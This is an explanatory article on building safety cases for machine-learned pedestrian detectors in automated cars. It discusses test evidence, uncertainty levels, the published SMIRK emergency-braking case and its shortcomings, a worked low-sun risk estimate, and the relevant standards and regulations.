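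A detector can also satisfy the formula while missing everyone in a rare condition. Developers can prevent this by adding requirements to the guarantees. Burton suggests limiting successive errors or requiring that errors be spread evenly across classes of input. A team can also write a separate contract for low sun with its own acceptance criterion, but this approach protects people only in conditions that someone has identified.

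### Four questions for a test result

Burton and colleagues apply the contract to a pedestrian detector. The detector must find people of X by Y pixels, even when C% of the person is hidden, with fewer than FP% false positives and fewer than FN% false negatives per frame. Its bounding boxes may be off by at most V pixels vertically and H pixels horizontally. The letters stand for values that a carmaker would have to derive from its hazards. Even with good values, a percentage per frame does not distinguish scattered misses from a long run of consecutive misses. Burton's 2022 paper uses a better criterion, which applies to each pedestrian over any sequence of N images.

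Developers who claim that a detector meets its contract have to infer this from its score on a sample. Burton and colleagues test that inference by asking four questions about an ordinary test set and about a method that searches exhaustively for small changes to an image that would alter the network's output.

| Question | Ordinary test set | Exhaustive search around single images |
|---|---|---|
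| Can it reveal faults? | It measures overall performance but may hide systematic faults | Only faults caused by the changes the testers defined |
| Is the measure relevant? | Errors on realistic images are real weaknesses, but the car's surroundings may differ | The link between a change's size and road safety is unclear |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the training data's biases, and may lack critical rare cases | It depends heavily on the starting images |
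| Can results be extrapolated? | Only as far as the size and mix of the data allow | No clear method exists |

The questions about faults and representativeness are hard to answer with the same data. A representative sample contains very few people in low sun, and adding many more would make it unsuitable for estimating an overall rate. A team therefore needs a separate sample for each question. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recommend verification data with more hard cases than ordinary driving would supply. Their method, AMLAS, builds the safety case for a machine-learned component alongside the component itself.

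Burton and colleagues also ran an experiment on what error counts leave out. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a set of street images, and selected "feature maps" that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian. A feature map records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. They then took 383 images from Munich and compared the maps' responses with and without the lower half of every detected pedestrian covered. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower half of the pedestrian's box exceeded its average over the whole image. The ten maps they report were active in 80% to 85% of cases without the cover and in 5% to 25% with it.

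So parts of this network specialise in legs. That is not a fault in itself, and the experiment didn't measure how many of the covered pedestrians the network then missed. But testers who know about the leg maps can measure detection of people behind parked cars separately. A single miss rate for all partly hidden people would not show that hidden legs matter more than a hidden shoulder. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' later results on people with hidden legs suggest that separate testing is worth doing.

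### Evidence about causes

In his 2022 paper, Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

1. Direct measurement of the failure rate, for example on a representative test set.
2. Tests of particular weaknesses, such as runs of errors, sensitivity to noise or poor performance under a known triggering condition.
3. Measures during operation, such as monitors and comparisons with another sensor. Their value depends on diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors that they catch.
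4. Measures during design, such as better training data, a different network or a narrower operational design domain.

The categories depend on each other. If the failure rate is too high in low sun, tests of the second kind may show that the cause is a lack of low-sun training images. The team can add such images, which is a design measure, but then has to measure the failure rate again. Burton also points out that some errors have no good remedy during operation. A plausibility check can reject a false box, but it has nothing to check when the network misses a pedestrian. Training a network for fewer misses can therefore make sense, even if it produces some scattered false positives that later software can filter out.

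Even when every measurement meets its target, concluding that the whole system is safe enough still requires an inductive step. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines which parts of that step developers can quantify. It uses a four-level scale of uncertainty, applied here to low sun.

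| Level | Example | How far numbers help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance in the world | Whether the detector misses the next person | A variance describes it |
| 2. Error in the estimate | The true miss rate after 300 tests | A confidence interval describes it |
| 3. Completeness of the evidence | Whether the tests included enough kinds of road and clothing | Subjective probabilities may help |
| 4. Knowledge of how things work | Whether the sun's height is what makes the detector fail | People can only judge or rank it |

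Another thousand tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval at level 2 but leave levels 3 and 4 unchanged. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd place one of the most serious doubts at level 4, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, or operating it in simpler surroundings, where assumptions are easier to justify.

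### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, along with its software and data. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network finds one, a monitor compares that part of the image with the training data and can reject the detection as unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the monitor accepts the detection.

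The monitor is meant to prevent braking for things like traffic cones. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, so the limit on false positives is much stricter than the limit on misses. Borg and colleagues tested the system on 208,884 images that they had not used to develop it.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
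| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process ten images a second, and in the system tests no image took longer than about 0.05 seconds.

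The network alone exceeded the limit on false positives, so the safety case depends on the monitor. Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 of 330 false positives but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. It added about nine misses for every false positive it removed, and all of the new misses were within 50 metres of the car.

With the monitor, SMIRK fails the last requirement in the table. As written, the requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but this happened in 2.3% of them. Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3% and recorded a pass. The misses also came in runs, since independent misses at the same rate would have put more than one miss in only about 0.4% of sequences.

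The averages also don't show who went undetected. The test images include only three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The training images contained no construction worker, and the monitor apparently rejected him as unfamiliar. Each figure walks through the same scenes, so about 29,000 of the images show him within 50 metres. The complete system missed him in about 9% of those, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom the network missed most often without the monitor, but not for the construction worker.

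These misses caused no failures in tests of the whole system. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed 25 repeats with slightly different speeds and positions, and never braked for a cone or a similar object. But 50 successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, even if they were a random sample of real encounters.

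Some of SMIRK's limits come from earlier work. The 93% was an example value in the AMLAS guidance, though Borg and colleagues checked that it worked for SMIRK. The five-frame rule comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020). Their camera took 30 images a second, so five frames lasted a sixth of a second. SMIRK's camera takes ten a second, so five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

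SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural road with clear markings, a speed limit of 70 km/h and no other traffic, on a clear day with the sun overhead and clean sensors. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The domain excludes low sun, night, rain, fog, dirty lenses, groups of people, and anyone sitting or lying on the road. Borg and colleagues also exclude attacks, as ISO 21448 does. They require images that show the effects of known system failures, but the scripts they describe vary only the figure or object and its position and movement.

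They chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case at all. In a real car, someone would have to show that the system detects when it leaves those conditions. An early version of the monitor analyzed the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes. The final version therefore analyzes only the area around the detected object.

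### An argument for pedestrians in low sun

Suppose a company wants to extend a driverless car's safety case to cover low sun. The numbers here are invented. Low sun occurs in 0.2% of the car's encounters with pedestrians, and the company allows it to cause at most 5 dangerous failures per million encounters of all kinds.

| Step | Claim or measure | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car doesn't brake for a person whom the camera loses in the glare | Glare also produces false objects, and braking for those is more dangerous |
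| Triggering condition | The sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the camera's direction | Reflections from a wet road cause the misses, even when the sun is higher |
| Design measure | The car slows to 30 km/h, from which it can stop in 13 metres | On a wet road it may need about 23 metres |
| Targeted test | The detector dangerously misses fewer than 1 person in 100 | The staged encounters are too alike to count as independent |
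| Monitor | It flags at least 90% of the dangerous misses | It catches the misses that testers provoke but not those that occur naturally |
| Residual estimate | Low sun causes about 3 dangerous failures per million encounters | Many real low-sun encounters differ from all the tests |
| Field reporting | Staff find dangerous misses and stop low-sun driving in time | The misses leave no trace in the records |

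The limits of 15° and 30° are easy to enforce, but whether they match the conditions that blind the detector is a level 4 question. The team can test this by staging encounters just outside the limits. If the detector also fails there, the condition is too narrow.

For the targeted test, the rule of three requires about 300 independent encounters without a dangerous miss. Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce that number, but only if the team already had good reason to trust the detector in low sun. To keep the encounters independent, the team has to vary the people, clothes, streets, cars and days.

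The monitor is harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that it fails to flag fewer than 10% of dangerous misses, the team needs about 30 such misses, and the monitor must flag all of them. But if the detector fails in fewer than 1 encounter in 100, collecting 30 natural failures takes at least about 3,000 encounters. Improving the detector increases the number of encounters needed to test its monitor. The team could provoke failures with stronger glare, but strong glare is probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

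After an alarm, the car has to stop safely without relying on the blinded camera. About 60 successful trials would show that this fallback fails less than 5% of the time. The product of these limits gives the residual risk per encounter:

0.002 × 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.0000029

This is 2.9 per million, within the company's limit of 5. But the calculation combines three bounds, each with 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence in the result as a whole, the team needs about 410 detector tests, 39 flagged misses and 80 fallback trials.

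The estimate still assumes that the tests resemble real low-sun encounters. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to include inputs for which this is false. In their example, a system may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs on German roads. With 100,000 test images and a confidence level of 99.99%, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. But the car might cross into France, or Germany might change the design of its signs. Kläs and colleagues assume that the system fails on every input outside the tested scope:

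total failure rate ≤ tested rate × (1 − share outside) + share outside

If 0.05% of inputs fall outside the conditions the test covers, the test has to show a miss rate of 0.15% instead of 0.2%. That share comes from fleet data and expert estimates, because statistics alone usually can't provide it.

The same reasoning weakens the low-sun argument much more. Suppose 5% of real low-sun encounters are unlike any of the tests, perhaps because of snow on the ground or a scratched windscreen. If the detector and monitor both fail in all of them, the residual risk rises from about 3 to about 100 per million. The risk stays below 5 per million only if such encounters make up no more than about 0.1% of low-sun encounters. The staged tests can't be used to estimate this share, because the team chose what to stage. The team could instead review 3,000 low-sun encounters from ordinary driving. If every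 one resembled something in the tests, that would support a share below 0.1%, although someone would have to decide what counts as resembling.

Reports from the road can later confirm or undermine the estimate. At 2.9 per million, 100,000 encounters should produce about 0.3 dangerous failures. If the estimate is right, the probability of three or more is about 0.3%, so after that many the company should stop driving in low sun until it knows why. The blinded camera's output won't show that it missed a person, but reviewers may find that person in later frames or in another sensor's data.

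Reviewers also have to look for hazards that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was already in clinical trials and clinical use when a new hazard appeared. The system could correctly recognise a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team revised its original hazard analysis.

### What standards and regulators ask for

AMLAS divides the work into six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, developers produce documents that fill in part of a standard argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign detector. It has to find a sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

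They translate all three requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which has the same problems as other aggregate metrics. However, the method requires developers to justify the translation and to test performance under different levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels in the example give up to 1,728 combinations. Running 300 independent trials for each of the 1,728 would take more than half a million trials.

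Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics, justify the choice of data and monitor the system in use. They also stress that AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers have to combine it with a standard for the whole system.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, suitable data, an analysis of possible errors and an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case for the complete product. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark for performance.

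Other industries differ in how far they have adapted to machine learning. EN 50129 has long required safety cases for European railway signalling, though mainly for equipment whose behaviour engineers can specify. The EU's aviation safety agency has published guidance under which applicants define the operating conditions of a learned component and show that their data cover those conditions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

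Safety rules for cars differ by country. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after a defect appears, as it did with Tesla and Waymo. The EU approves vehicles before sale. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. None of these rules sets a permitted miss rate for low sun, so developers have to derive one and justify it.

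### Confirmation bias and judgement

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. A well-known example is the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was full of errors, and that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

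SMIRK's safety case has a milder version of this problem. Engineers who hadn't developed the network led its verification, yet the safety case records a pass for a requirement that the system failed. This may have been a simple mistake, but people have less reason to recheck a pass than a failure, so a wrongly recorded pass is more likely to go uncorrected.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that outsiders are able to find this error because Borg and colleagues published the requirement, the result and the limit they used. Outsiders could not have found it from a bare statement that SMIRK had met all its requirements. This is a good argument for safety cases that independent people read, but a weak one for cases that stay inside the company that wrote them.

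Developers can also make looking for weaknesses part of building the safety argument. Burton and Herd use a method that adds a separate confidence argument. For each important link in the safety argument, the developers ask whether the assumed context is right, whether the evidence is sound and whether the conclusion follows from it. They must then record the remaining doubts and explain why these are tolerable. The doubts in the low-sun table are of this kind. But the people who wrote the safety argument may also write the list of doubts, and they may leave out the ones they can't answer.

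Another criticism is that a safety case rests on judgement. Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence in the whole argument, but Burton and Herd note that these methods need a confidence value for each part, and those values are partly subjective. Burton adds that safety engineers have described how to structure such arguments without saying in detail what evidence would be good enough.

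A purely statistical test also requires judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as low sun, a dangerous miss or an independent trial. A safety case at least states these decisions openly so that others can dispute them. In the low-sun example, the argument holds only if no more than about 0.1% of real low-sun encounters are unlike the tests. An assessor who puts that share at 1% gets a residual risk of about 23 per million and should reject the argument, even if the car passed every test.
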